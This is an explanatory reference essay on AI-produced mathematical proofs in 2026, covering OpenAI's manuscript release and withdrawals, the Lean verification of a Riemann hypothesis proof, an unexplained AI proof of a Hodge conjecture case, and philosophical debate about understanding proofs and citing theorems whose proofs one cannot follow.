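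In its notes on the release, OpenAI warns that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in the guide *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). On 7 October, less than a day after publishing, OpenAI withdrew three papers. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on.

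OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) lists repairs to proofs, corrections to statements and an outdated citation, and clearer assumptions and dependencies. A company spokesperson said OpenAI would fix errors promptly where it could and withdraw a paper where it could not. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal in research mathematics.

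| What was counted | Early October 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the release | 372 | |
| Reported as fully solved | 63%, about 234 problems | |
| With a complete Lean proof | 42%, about 156 problems | |
| Theorems with some Lean code | | 290, of which about 38 lack the paper's main theorem |
| Papers withdrawn | 3 | 3 |
| Papers revised in the first days | 14 | |

The October figures come from Leech and colleagues, and the November ones from Buzzard's post on Xena. The two counts of Lean proofs use different units, because one problem can have several papers and theorems. Buzzard also found that "some Lean code" can mean much less than a proof of the paper's result. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 but not the headline theorem, and OpenAI had never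 claimed otherwise.

In early October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements match the original problems. A month later, Buzzard said that for many of the papers nobody had yet run all four tests, but expected them to succeed.

Three of the 722 papers have been withdrawn, and all three withdrawals trace back to a single mistake. That is a low rate, but it includes only the errors that people have found. Readers will probably find a mistake in a short, widely read combinatorics paper within days, while one deep inside an argument that few people can follow might go unnoticed for years. None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code, so the withdrawals are not evidence against the formalised results. They do show that a paper in the release could look finished and still be impossible to fix.

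### Where the October proof stands

The October proof was still unconfirmed when Век relayed Kim's remarks, and nobody appears to have announced a Lean version of it. By early December, no specialist had publicly vouched for the whole argument, and nobody had publicly reported a fatal error. It is still unclear whether the proof is correct or whether anyone understands it.

OpenAI has left the October proof in the release, although it is unclear whether the paper was among the 14 that the company revised. One of the three withdrawn papers, on eightfolds, is worryingly close in subject, since it concerns split Weil classes like those in the older approach to the CM case. The October proof does not cite that paper, but the same model produced both, and the withdrawn argument failed because of a sign error. The survey also contains a warning about signs in the final part of the October proof.

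There are also reasons to be fairly optimistic. The theorem agrees with everything already known, including Markman's results in low dimensions, and most people who believe the Hodge conjecture would expect it to be true. This makes the theorem more plausible but is only weak evidence that the October argument proves it. The paper has also been public for two months, people in the field have a strong interest in it, and the eightfold error shows that mistakes in the area can surface quickly. The proof is perhaps more likely right than wrong, but a careful author who uses the theorem should still say where it comes from.

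A complete Lean version would settle whether the proof is correct, but it would be a large project. The 3,900 lines of the October paper rely on a much larger body of older work, which the paper can cite. A complete Lean proof would need all of that work in Lean too, and much of it may not have been formalized yet.

The other result that OpenAI obtained outside its fixed procedure was easier to check. It rules out part of the region where the zeros of the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, might have been. Leech and colleagues note that it has a Lean proof, which somebody outside OpenAI has replicated, and that its statement takes only nine lines because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. The 10,000 extra lines for the Hodge conjecture may be one reason why the Hodge proof came without a certificate.

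Formalising the October proof looks much less daunting than it would have a year earlier. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Axiom has formalised the Stacks Project, a huge textbook of algebraic geometry, and the Weil conjectures, which concern the number of solutions of equations over finite fields. Some of that code should be useful here. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper, so a specialist who wanted to rely on the October theorem could at least start formalising its proof.

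One could also begin by formalising only what is new and taking the older theorems as assumptions. For the October proof, the new parts might be the chain of two-row swaps, the continuity step and the sign conventions. Referees have already examined most of the older theorems, so this would remove doubt about the least certain parts. Whoever writes the partial version would have to copy each assumption accurately, because one that is slightly too strong can make a false result provable.

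Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that a rushed effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. For example, if a hurried project on the Hodge conjecture produced a subtly wrong definition of an algebraic cycle and others built on it, each later theorem could pass the kernel's checks and still be about the wrong objects.

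### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026, is the opposite case. It has a certificate, but its 17 million lines of Lean came with only a four-page note. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. Specialists would once have needed months or years to check a claim like this.

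This time it took a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement dated 21 November, the volunteers who maintain and use the software declared "full confidence" in the proof. Two organisations endorsed it, the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative. The communities had worked through Buzzard's four questions:

| Question | What could go wrong | What the communities did |
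|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | A bad definition makes it too easy. | They used the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
| Does the code compile? | The library contains errors or missing pieces. | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof. |
| Does it prove that statement? | The final theorem only resembles the right one. | They put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and compared the two with two independent tools. |
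| Is the raw proof valid? | A bug in the kernel lets a false proof through. | They ran it through Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different languages. |

Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the raw proof, a plain data file, so malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines could not have interfered.

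The communities certified one exact statement, the Mathlib version of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeta function alone. It is short enough for a number theorist to read and agree with. Torres describes Alpöge's release more broadly, as a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the same claim to a large family of related functions.

Nobody can do the same with the proof. Alpöge estimated that a version in ordinary mathematical prose would run to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it would take almost seven years at a hundred pages a day, an unrealistic pace for research mathematics. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, writes that no human has read the Lean code, and that it almost certainly contains new connections between branches of mathematics, though nobody knows where. Hardly anyone had expected the hypothesis to be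 false, since computer tests had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros. Mathematicians had hoped to learn from a proof why it is true.

On 20 November the blogger and computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose comments Torres summarises, called a Lean certificate the strongest check available and said he expected it to take years to extract the ideas. The communities end their statement by looking forward to the work that will explain those ideas.

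The October proof is in some ways easier to deal with than the Riemann proof. It is written in prose, is short enough to read in full, and uses methods from literature that specialists know. Someone may well understand it first, even though only the Riemann proof is certainly correct.

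## What it means to understand a proof

Kim's remark, as Мамров relays it in Russian, translates as "I don't know whether anyone understands this proof even today." It is easy to confuse with two stronger claims:

- No one understands the proof.
- No one can understand the proof.

Kim's remark is only about what Kim knows. Kim did not claim that no one understands the proof, or that no one can. The first claim would be false if even one person understood the proof, including someone Kim had never heard of. The second also covers people who haven't tried yet, and seven weeks of silence are hardly evidence for that.

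On 7 October, the day after the release, Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by any human yet, and that the race to understand them had just started. Kim spoke much later and more cautiously, about one proof.

Whether these claims are true also depends on what "understand" means. Someone who has checked every line of a proof might claim to understand it, and so might someone who can sketch it on a blackboard but has never checked the lemmas.

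### Four grades of understanding

*The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) compares two ways of adding the numbers from 1 to 100. Adding them one at a time gives 5,050. The result is certain, but the calculation doesn't show why it comes out that way. The other method is to write the numbers in a row, write them again backwards underneath, and add each column. Each of the hundred columns adds up to 101, so the two rows together make 10,100, and one row makes half of that, 5,050.

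A person can understand this second proof to different degrees. The lowest is to follow each step. A patient reader could check all hundred columns and accept the division at the end without noticing why the columns agree.

Seeing the plan means noticing that each move to the right adds one to the upper number and subtracts one from the lower number, so the total cannot change.

Knowing why each hypothesis is needed takes more understanding. The pairing works because the numbers are evenly spaced. With the squares 1, 4, 9, …, 10,000, the first column adds up to 10,001 and the second to 9,805, so the method fails.

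The highest grade of understanding is being able to adapt or repair the argument. Someone at this level can immediately add up 3, 7, 11, …, 399, because each of the hundred columns adds up to 402. If a student puts a 0 at the front of the original list, notices that each column now adds up to 100, and gets 5,000, the same person can see that the student miscounted the columns, since there are now 101.

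These grades don't always come in this order. The outline of the October proof earlier in this reference gives a reader some idea of the plan without explaining any step in full. A referee might follow every step and still be unable to say why the argument goes through the complex ball.

Some hypotheses in the October theorem are easier to explain than others. The proof can't start without complex multiplication, which it uses to turn Hodge classes into relations between signs. It is much less obvious why surfaces from the ball are the right source of cycles, or whether other surfaces would work too.

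Repairing an error is probably the best test of understanding, since nobody can do it by repeating the text. Suppose a reader found that one of the Hecke operators had the wrong normalisation. Anyone who had followed the steps could report the mistake, but someone who understood the argument well could also say whether a second sign cancels it or whether the surface now carries the wrong class. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis argues that the many errors in published mathematics do little damage because human authors usually have a meaningful idea that points in the right direction, so others can fix the details.

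Readers of AI proofs often have more trouble understanding the overall plan than the individual steps. Bessis quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt on the solutions that AI models submitted to the First Proof challenge in February. According to Litt, the main ideas and obstacles were usually identifiable in the human solutions but often completely unclear in the AI ones.

Poor writing is only part of the reason. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites earlier studies that found AI proofs to be wordy, overly focused on local details, and more reliant on algebraic procedure than on structural insight. The paper's own experiment uses Euclid's *Elements*, where each proof cites earlier propositions, and compares the citations in AI proofs with those in Thomas Heath's classic English translation. The citations from separate AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other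 as to the human ones, and AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge on more complex propositions. The result suggests that better prose alone would not make an AI proof read like a human one, though Euclid's propositions are far more elementary than the Hodge conjecture.

### Four test cases

The grades come apart most clearly in extreme cases:

| | Follow each step | See the plan | Know why hypotheses are needed | Adapt or repair |
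|---|---|---|---|---|
| An oracle answers only "true" or "false" | There are no steps | No | Only whether they are needed | No |
| Only a machine can read the proof | Any single step, but not all of them | No | Only where the proof uses them | Only with a machine |
| Somebody understands each part, but nobody the whole | Yes, as a group | Only if someone can join the parts | Within each part | Within each part |
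| The only expert has died | Yes, from the text | If the expert wrote it down, or someone works it out again | Same | Same |

Yehuda Rav, a philosopher of mathematics, imagined an oracle of this kind in 1999. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) adopts Rav's point that a proof contains far more knowledge than the theorem it proves. It also notes that mathematicians routinely look for new proofs of known theorems, which would be odd if they only wanted to know whether the theorems were true.

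If Kim asked the oracle about the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, it would answer "true". Kim could then ask about all abelian varieties and learn whether the CM hypothesis is needed, but not why.

With enough patience, however, one could get a complete proof out of the oracle. The statement "There is a formal proof of this theorem that begins with the letter *a*" is either true or false, so one can ask the oracle about it. One could find each symbol of the proof with seven such questions, each halving a list of 128 possible symbols. The resulting proof would be valid, but one might still have no idea what it meant.

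That is the position of a person with a proof that only a machine can read, such as the 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis. A Lean expert could pick any line and work out why it is valid, but nobody will do this for all of them. One can also delete an assumption and see which lines the checker rejects. This shows where the proof uses the assumption, although another proof might not need it.

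People already often use software that no one understands. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that anyone can train a neural network to beat a chess grandmaster, but no one can look at its matrices and explain what it has learned about chess. People accept such a program because it works when they run it. Nesterov compares this with David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A proof need not be readable to meet this definition.

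The classification of finite simple groups is the standard example of a proof that no one has read in full, although different mathematicians have read its parts. Mathematicians can understand such a proof collectively even if no single mathematician understands all of it. Kim's "anyone" could refer to a single mathematician or to mathematicians collectively.

The October proof could easily end up like this, with a different specialist for each of its three areas. Errors could then go unnoticed where the parts meet, for example in the sign conventions, because each specialist might assume that someone else had checked them. For the whole proof to be understood, at least one person would need to know exactly what each part provides for the next.

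When the only person who understands a proof dies, nobody understands it any more, even though the text hasn't changed. Whether a proof is understood therefore depends on who is alive and what they know, as well as on what is written down. Students and lecture notes can make the loss much less serious. Even without them, later readers know that a human once understood the argument, so they have good reason to think they can too.

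Readers of the October proof have no such assurance. An AI model wrote it, so there is no former expert whose notes they could look for. People may well be able to understand the proof, but nobody has yet shown this by explaining it.

### The argument that understanding is the aim

Kim said that it is good to have the problem solved. Many mathematicians would add that a solution nobody understands misses most of the point. Laid out in steps, their argument goes roughly like this:

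1. A proof does two jobs. It establishes that a theorem is true, and it shows people why.
2. A proof can do the first job without the second.
3. When that happens, mathematicians go on looking for the reason.
4. They valued the solution of a famous problem largely as a sign that somebody had understood something new.
5. So a correct answer that nobody understands does not achieve what the problem was for.

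The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede defend the opening steps in most detail. In *After Math* (2026), they distinguish between proof in the logical sense, which can be checked mechanically, and intelligible proof, which gives experts ideas they can grasp, share and use. The two used to go together because no human could produce an enormously complicated valid proof without grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. With AI models, a valid proof no longer guarantees that anyone has grasped those ideas.

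De Toffoli and Duede write about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which came with a Lean version and a manuscript. They call it an answer but not a "solution", which for them requires a proof that is both valid and intelligible.

They apply the same standard to intelligible arguments with gaps. In the 1970s William Thurston announced a theorem about the geometry of a large class of three-dimensional spaces. His insight was widely admired, but his proofs were incomplete. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn used the theorem to illustrate how a great idea without a full proof can become a roadblock.

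Mathematicians seem to keep looking for reasons why a theorem is true even after it has been proved. A guest on Science Friday's *Could AI make mathematicians obsolete?* says that people win almost as much acclaim for reproving old theorems as for proving new ones, and expects mathematicians to respond to an incomprehensible AI proof by looking for their own.

Thurston made the best-known case for this conclusion in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Collas (2026) recounts in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Thurston sets aside the question of how mathematicians prove theorems and asks how they advance human understanding of mathematics. Bessis quotes Thurston's later, blunter version: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

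Thurston recounts in the essay that as a young man he proved a string of strong theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a few years people were leaving the subject and advising students to stay away, because they had heard that he was using up its problems. Thurston didn't believe that the subject was exhausted. His papers had been hard to read for anyone without his background, and they had left others with little to do. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into giving other people the tools to think about them.

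In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, expressed a similar worry about AI companies. Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, who include Pierre Deligne, who proved the theorem on absolute Hodge classes, describe famous problems as landmarks by which mathematicians could measure their understanding. In the past, a solution was a sure sign of new insight, and years of talks and simplification might turn it into a textbook chapter. They say the real goal is understanding, for which solving problems is a proxy, and warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could do lasting harm. If nobody develops the ideas in AI proofs, they write, "the crucial human transmission chain between mathematicians would be lost".

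Bessis gives a reason the proxy worked for so long. Inventing the right concept is often the hardest part of mathematics, but outsiders have difficulty judging it. A proof of a famous conjecture was easier to judge, and finding one nearly always required a new concept.

Ana Caraiani, the Imperial mathematician whom the Financial Times quoted alongside Kim, takes much the same view. According to Mamrov, she stressed that in mathematics it is crucial to know why as well as what. She said the work has always involved building structures and understanding them, much as one tries to understand the universe, as well as proving results. She called the apparent proof of the Riemann hypothesis in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had built, but she worried that AI companies could gain influence over scientific institutions and increase inequality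 in research.

The argument's weak point is its move from "an aim" to "the aim". The evidence shows that mathematicians want to understand, and perhaps that they want this most, but not that they want nothing else. De Toffoli and Duede themselves call the Navier–Stokes formalisation a genuine and important contribution, and the medallists write of a "primary goal", which leaves room for others.

### What an answer is worth by itself

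Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind made the most direct case for answers, in one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but sees understanding as partly a luxury. Nature is full of things that people don't fully understand, and if mathematics is worth doing because it discovers what is true, then truths found by machine are welcome. Experts have always been selective about what they understand, and it may take a "village" of mathematicians to interpret an AI proof, as it does for some human proofs.

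Kim's experience supports part of this, since the theorem was useful whether or not anyone could explain its proof. Likewise, writing the October proof beautifully would not make Milne's conditional theorems any stronger.

Understanding a proof is also different from being convinced of its result. *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians* rejects the idea that one can only be convinced of a claim by understanding its proof, and doubts that anybody lives by that rule. So one can consistently believe the October theorem, use it, and still regret not knowing why it holds.

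M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, wrote the other response in *Proofs and Prompts*. Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding but finds it strange for the profession to say so now, after decades of judging people by their lists of papers. The criticism of the profession is fair but does little to weaken the medallists' argument. If universities also mistook theorems for understanding, that is another example of a proxy replacing what it was meant to measure.

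A more practical objection is that understanding can come later. When Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he did not fully understand, the mathematician Brian Conrad called this outrageous. Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). Calegari thinks Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. He tells students that understanding is the goal, but sees no sense in throwing away a proof because nobody understands it. He wrote that "the work on RH can begin" now that the proof exists.

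### Explanations from AI models

In the October post, Aaronson argued that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 groups of papers would find new uses for them, some practical, and that this was a reason to keep human understanding at the centre. But he raised the possibility that AI models could also understand the ideas, and he allowed an exception for readers who are happy to let the models both understand and apply them.

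This could mean that a model explains the proof to people, or that people no longer need the explanation. If a model can adapt an argument and repair it when a step fails, it meets the most demanding of the four grades, at least in what it can do. Nguyen's defence of useful truths would then apply, but Thurston's view would not, because he was asking about human understanding.

Aaronson's post also includes an early account of reading a proof with a model's help. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture and started reading the paper that night. She found it so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what a central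 component was meant to achieve, Astra put together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

The model therefore gave Moshkovitz something close to a statement of the plan, which the paper lacked. She still described the construction as alien and suspected there might be a more natural proof. She also thought people had a lot to learn from it.

Other mathematicians find AI models useful for this kind of work. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) mentions using AI to understand ideas better, as well as to prove and formalise theorems. Doğan doubts that models could become extremely good at proving theorems without progress on understanding. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *The fall of the theorem economy* goes further and expects superhuman models to make their results as readable as human limits allow.

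Models may not learn to write readable proofs without some effort from the companies that train them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) argues that nothing in a model's training favours a readable proof over an unreadable one. The main reward comes from the proof checker, and no reward depends on a reader's opinion.

*Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026), a paper on neural networks, also provides some direct evidence of the difficulty. AI agents searched for proofs using a shared Lean library. The authors then asked for a readable version, but the drafts remained hard to read despite a lot of prompting and revision. The authors eventually reconstructed the ideas themselves, which made the argument considerably simpler, and then formalised the simpler version. This is only one project, but its authors had advantages that Kim lacks, including direct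 access to the models and a formal proof.

### AI proofs that people have explained

People had turned AI proofs into readable ones before the October release. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes two cases. In April 2026 Liam Price submitted a solution, obtained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, to a problem of Paul Erdős. Others rewrote it, and by May a paper by Price, Terence Tao and six coauthors had expanded the key idea into a cleaner proof of a related conjecture.

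The second case is Alpöge's July counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerned when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Anyone could confirm the counterexample by calculation. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao offered something like one that month by rebuilding the counterexample from the multiplication of low-degree polynomials.

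The best-documented case from the autumn is the Komlós conjecture, which dates from the early 1980s. It concerns lists of vectors, each of length at most 1, in any number of dimensions. The conjecture is that each vector can be given a plus or minus sign so that no coordinate of the sum exceeds a constant *C* in absolute value, with the same *C* for every list. Choosing the signs at random is not enough, because the largest coordinate can then grow with the dimension.

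The AI system Odin, prompted by Guo, Fang and Lu, found the first proof of the Komlós conjecture. The proof was technical and relied on advanced mathematical tools. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026) describes what followed. Afonso Bandeira wrote up a simplified version, Karingula and Lovett found an elementary proof, and Nikhil Bansal explained a later algorithmic one. All of this, including the first proof, happened within thirty days. AI also contributed to some of the follow-up work.

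Hollom goes through a version of Karingula and Lovett's proof three times, first in outline, then with reasons for each idea, and finally in full. The reasons are meant to be thorough enough for a reader to fill in the details alone. The outline is short enough to give here:

1. Spread one unit of mass over the cube of points whose coordinates are all smaller than *C*, so that it balances at 0.
2. For each vector in turn, slide some of the mass along the vector, forwards or backwards, without letting any of it leave the cube. Choose the amount so that the balance point moves by exactly plus or minus that vector.
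3. After the last vector, the balance point is the signed total. Mass inside a cube balances at a point inside the cube, so no coordinate of the total exceeds *C*.

Each slide distorts the distribution, so later slides could run out of mass to move. The proof prevents this by setting aside in advance, for every vector, almost half of the mass at places from which that mass can safely move either way.

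Someone who has grasped this can see why the theorem is true, and also that the simpler proof gives a weaker bound. Hollom's proof gives *C* = 18√3, about 31, where Odin's gave 3√(2π), about 7.5. The paper also covers Kintali's result that no constant works for all dimensions if the total must stay small after every vector, not only after the last.

In *An Exposition of OpenAI's Planar Hot Spots Theorem*, Bañuelos (2026) reached all four grades for a different proof, with some help from AI. The theorem implies that in a flat, insulated plate with a smooth edge and no holes, the slowest-fading pattern of heat has its hottest and coldest points only on the edge. OpenAI's proof shows that if the pattern levels off at some point inside the plate, certain energies must all be zero, which leads to a contradiction.

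Bañuelos goes through this argument in detail and replaces one step with a different proof. The exposition also shows where the proof uses the plate's lack of holes. The proof relies on a map from a round disc to the plate, and no such map exists for a plate with a hole. Counterexamples show that the theorem can fail for such plates. In a companion paper, Bañuelos extends the result on hot and cold points to plates with rougher edges. The exposition appeared in November, but it is unclear how long the work took.

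Two other results have had quick follow-ups. On 17 October OpenAI posted a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which said that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites a November paper by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass subtitled "An elementary refutation of ETH". If that paper is as elementary as its subtitle suggests, people had a much more accessible argument within about six weeks, whether or not it grew out of OpenAI's.

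The other is OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), also from October, summarises the proof and, within a month of its release, adapts it to strengthen the bound. Such an adaptation would once have been strong evidence that a person understood the original, but AI models can now adapt arguments too.

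*Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (November 2026), a book-length proof, comes with a public table showing how far each result has been checked. No human reader had yet gone through its technical chapters line by line, and two of its four main theorems have no Lean proof. The book predicts that people will find a much shorter argument, but only after they have understood the long one.

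Some mathematicians have started to organise this work. On 24 October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) used *oai-math-revised* to invite everyone from students to professors to help rewrite OpenAI's papers, which they said could be hard to understand and lack citations. The Hodge paper would be an obvious candidate.

The October proof is probably harder to understand than most of these. The Komlós conjecture takes two lines to state, and its elementary proof needs little background, so many people could work on it at once. Far fewer people could read the Hodge proof, so it is not very surprising that two months have passed without a public explanation.

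A reader could begin by working through the October proof for a single variety, such as Mumford's fourfold. Markman's sheaves already provide cycles there, so the reader could compare the two constructions and see how the proof uses the surfaces from the complex ball.

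## Using a theorem whose proof one cannot follow

Number theorists often cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. A doctoral student can use Deligne's work on the Weil conjectures in a thesis without opening the papers, and few examiners would object. This is black-box use, which relies on what a theorem states and ignores how anyone proved it. The usual case for allowing it is short:

1. A mathematician may cite a theorem if they have good reason to believe it.
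2. Reliable checking, or the word of a reliable person, can give them good reason to believe it, even if they don't understand the proof.
3. So a mathematician may cite a theorem without understanding its proof.

The opening premise is too generous as it stands. Before November 2026 everyone had good reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, since computers had confirmed it for trillions of zeros. But nobody could cite it as a theorem, and mathematicians who needed it stated it as an assumption. They have good reason to be this strict. The Mertens conjecture, a statement about sums over whole numbers, had held for every number anyone had tried when Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

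The actual custom is that mathematicians need good reason to believe that a correct proof exists before they cite a theorem. Most people who believe the Hodge conjecture already believed the CM case, but to cite it as a theorem, they need reason to think that the October paper proves it.

### Taking a person's word for it

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that if A has evidence for a claim and B has good reason to think so, then B has good reason to believe the claim, even if B could never follow the evidence. Hardwig believes that relativity is correct but struggled with first-year calculus and can't read the books that support the theory. If beliefs like this were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because nobody can examine all the evidence alone.

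Researchers depend on each other in the same way, and Hardwig points out that most footnotes are appeals to authority. One of his examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 interesting events to find the 47 it wanted. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig suggests that in such cases either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the group knows it although no single member does.

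The October proof could eventually fit this description, if a specialist vouched for each of its three areas. But Hardwig holds that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

Suppose Kim hears from a colleague that the October proof is fine. The colleague heard it from somebody else, who noticed that OpenAI had not withdrawn the paper. Each of them has a reason to believe the proof, but none of them has read it, and a longer chain would be no better. Citations can mislead in the same way. *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* treats the CM case as proved, which a reader might take as an endorsement. It is unclear whether its authors checked the October proof, and if they didn't, their citation adds no evidence.

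Perhaps the chain could end with the model, since it produced the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that a hearer who trusts a speaker assumes the speaker is better placed to settle the matter. A human colleague has years of training and past work to support this assumption, whereas OpenAI's model has mainly the 722 papers of the October release, a real but very new track record.

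Hardwig also lets a layperson refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, and OpenAI clearly has one. Hardwig thinks such an interest matters less among peers, who can test each other's arguments, but few number theorists could test all three parts of the October proof.

### Taking a computer's word for it

Philosophers first argued seriously about computer proofs because of the four-colour theorem. It says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, roughly as follows:

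1. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible.
2. Compile a list of arrangements of countries such that this map must contain at least one of them. Appel and Haken's list had 1,834.
3. Show that the map can't contain any arrangement on the list. If it did, one could shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours, and use that colouring to get one for the original.

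Appel and Haken did much of the second step by hand and used a computer for the third. They acknowledge in their account that nobody can check the proof without a computer.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof from beginning to end. Here, people had to trust that a machine had worked properly, which they could learn only from experience. The slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote Tymoczko's conclusion that such use of computers "introduces empirical experiments into mathematics". On his argument, mathematicians still have good reason to believe the theorem, but it is less clear that they have a proof in the old sense, which the stricter custom requires.

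Tyler Burge replied in 1998 with a comparison to memory. Someone working on a long proof may rely on their memory of proving a lemma yesterday, but that doesn't turn the proof into an experiment on their brain. A review of Burge's essay collection *Cognition through Understanding* explains that his reply depends on a distinction between justification and "entitlement". A person has a justification for a belief if they can cite good reasons for it. An entitlement makes a belief reasonable even if they can't cite any. Burge holds that people are entitled to trust their memory unless they have grounds for doubt. He extends this to Appel and Haken's computer, because they understood the calculation it carried out and could have done it themselves, given enough time.

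The contrast with traditional proof is also weaker than Tymoczko suggests. Nesterov calls it a "convenient lie" that mathematical truth never depends on a community's consensus, because to his knowledge mathematicians have never submitted papers that strictly follow Hilbert's formal definition of a proof.

Burge's argument works well for Lean. Its kernel applies a fixed list of rules, and one could in principle say which inference it is checking and which rule it is using. The argument doesn't work for the model that wrote the October proof, because nobody can say what procedure the model follows when it writes a line. Trusting the model is more like trusting a weather forecaster with a good record, which is fairly close to what Tymoczko described.

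Mathematicians can avoid this problem by running a checker on the model's output, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. They can therefore cite that theorem with more confidence than the October theorem.

### Four precedents

Mathematicians had used results with very long or partly unreadable proofs before 2026. Four cases are especially helpful here, although in each someone understood the proof's plan.

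The classification of finite simple groups is the best precedent for relying on a proof that nobody has read in full. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but the part about quasithin groups depended on a long manuscript that its author had never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this gap only in 2004, in two volumes of more than 1,200 pages. Before then, many other papers used the classification, often with a note that their results depended on it. The gap turned out to be harmless, and the people familiar with that part of the proof knew where the gap was and roughly how to fill it.

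The four-colour theorem shows that authors can repair a proof even when it depends on a computer. Around 1981, Ulrich Schmidt checked some of the work done by hand for his master's thesis and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken corrected. The risk to the rest of mathematics was modest anyway, because comparatively few other theorems depended on this one.

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture shows that refereeing can fail even when the author is there to answer questions. The conjecture is that no way of packing equal balls is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Hales announced a proof in 1998, partly joint work with Samuel Ferguson, that relied on large computer calculations. After several years, the twelve referees assigned by the *Annals of Mathematics* reported that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify all of the calculations. Hales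 then organised a formal proof, which took until 2014, and reworked the argument to make it easier to formalise, a task that would have been much harder for someone who did not already understand the argument.

In the last case, the author himself had some doubts about the proof. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, asked the Lean community to check a theorem of his with Dustin Clausen, part of a new foundation for analysis. Scholze had written out a proof but suspected that nobody else had gone through the details. A team led by Johan Commelin checked the hardest part within about six months and, with Adam Topaz as co-leader, finished the rest in July 2022. Scholze answered questions along the way and said that he had learned what made his argument work. So a formal check can also improve understanding, at least when people write most of the code and discuss it with the author.

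| Theorem | Announced | Formal proof finished | People who could explain the plan before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of finite simple groups | 1983 | 2026 | Specialists in the different parts |
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | 2005 | Appel and Haken |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2014 | Hales and Ferguson |
| Clausen and Scholze's theorem | 2020 | 2022 | Clausen and Scholze |
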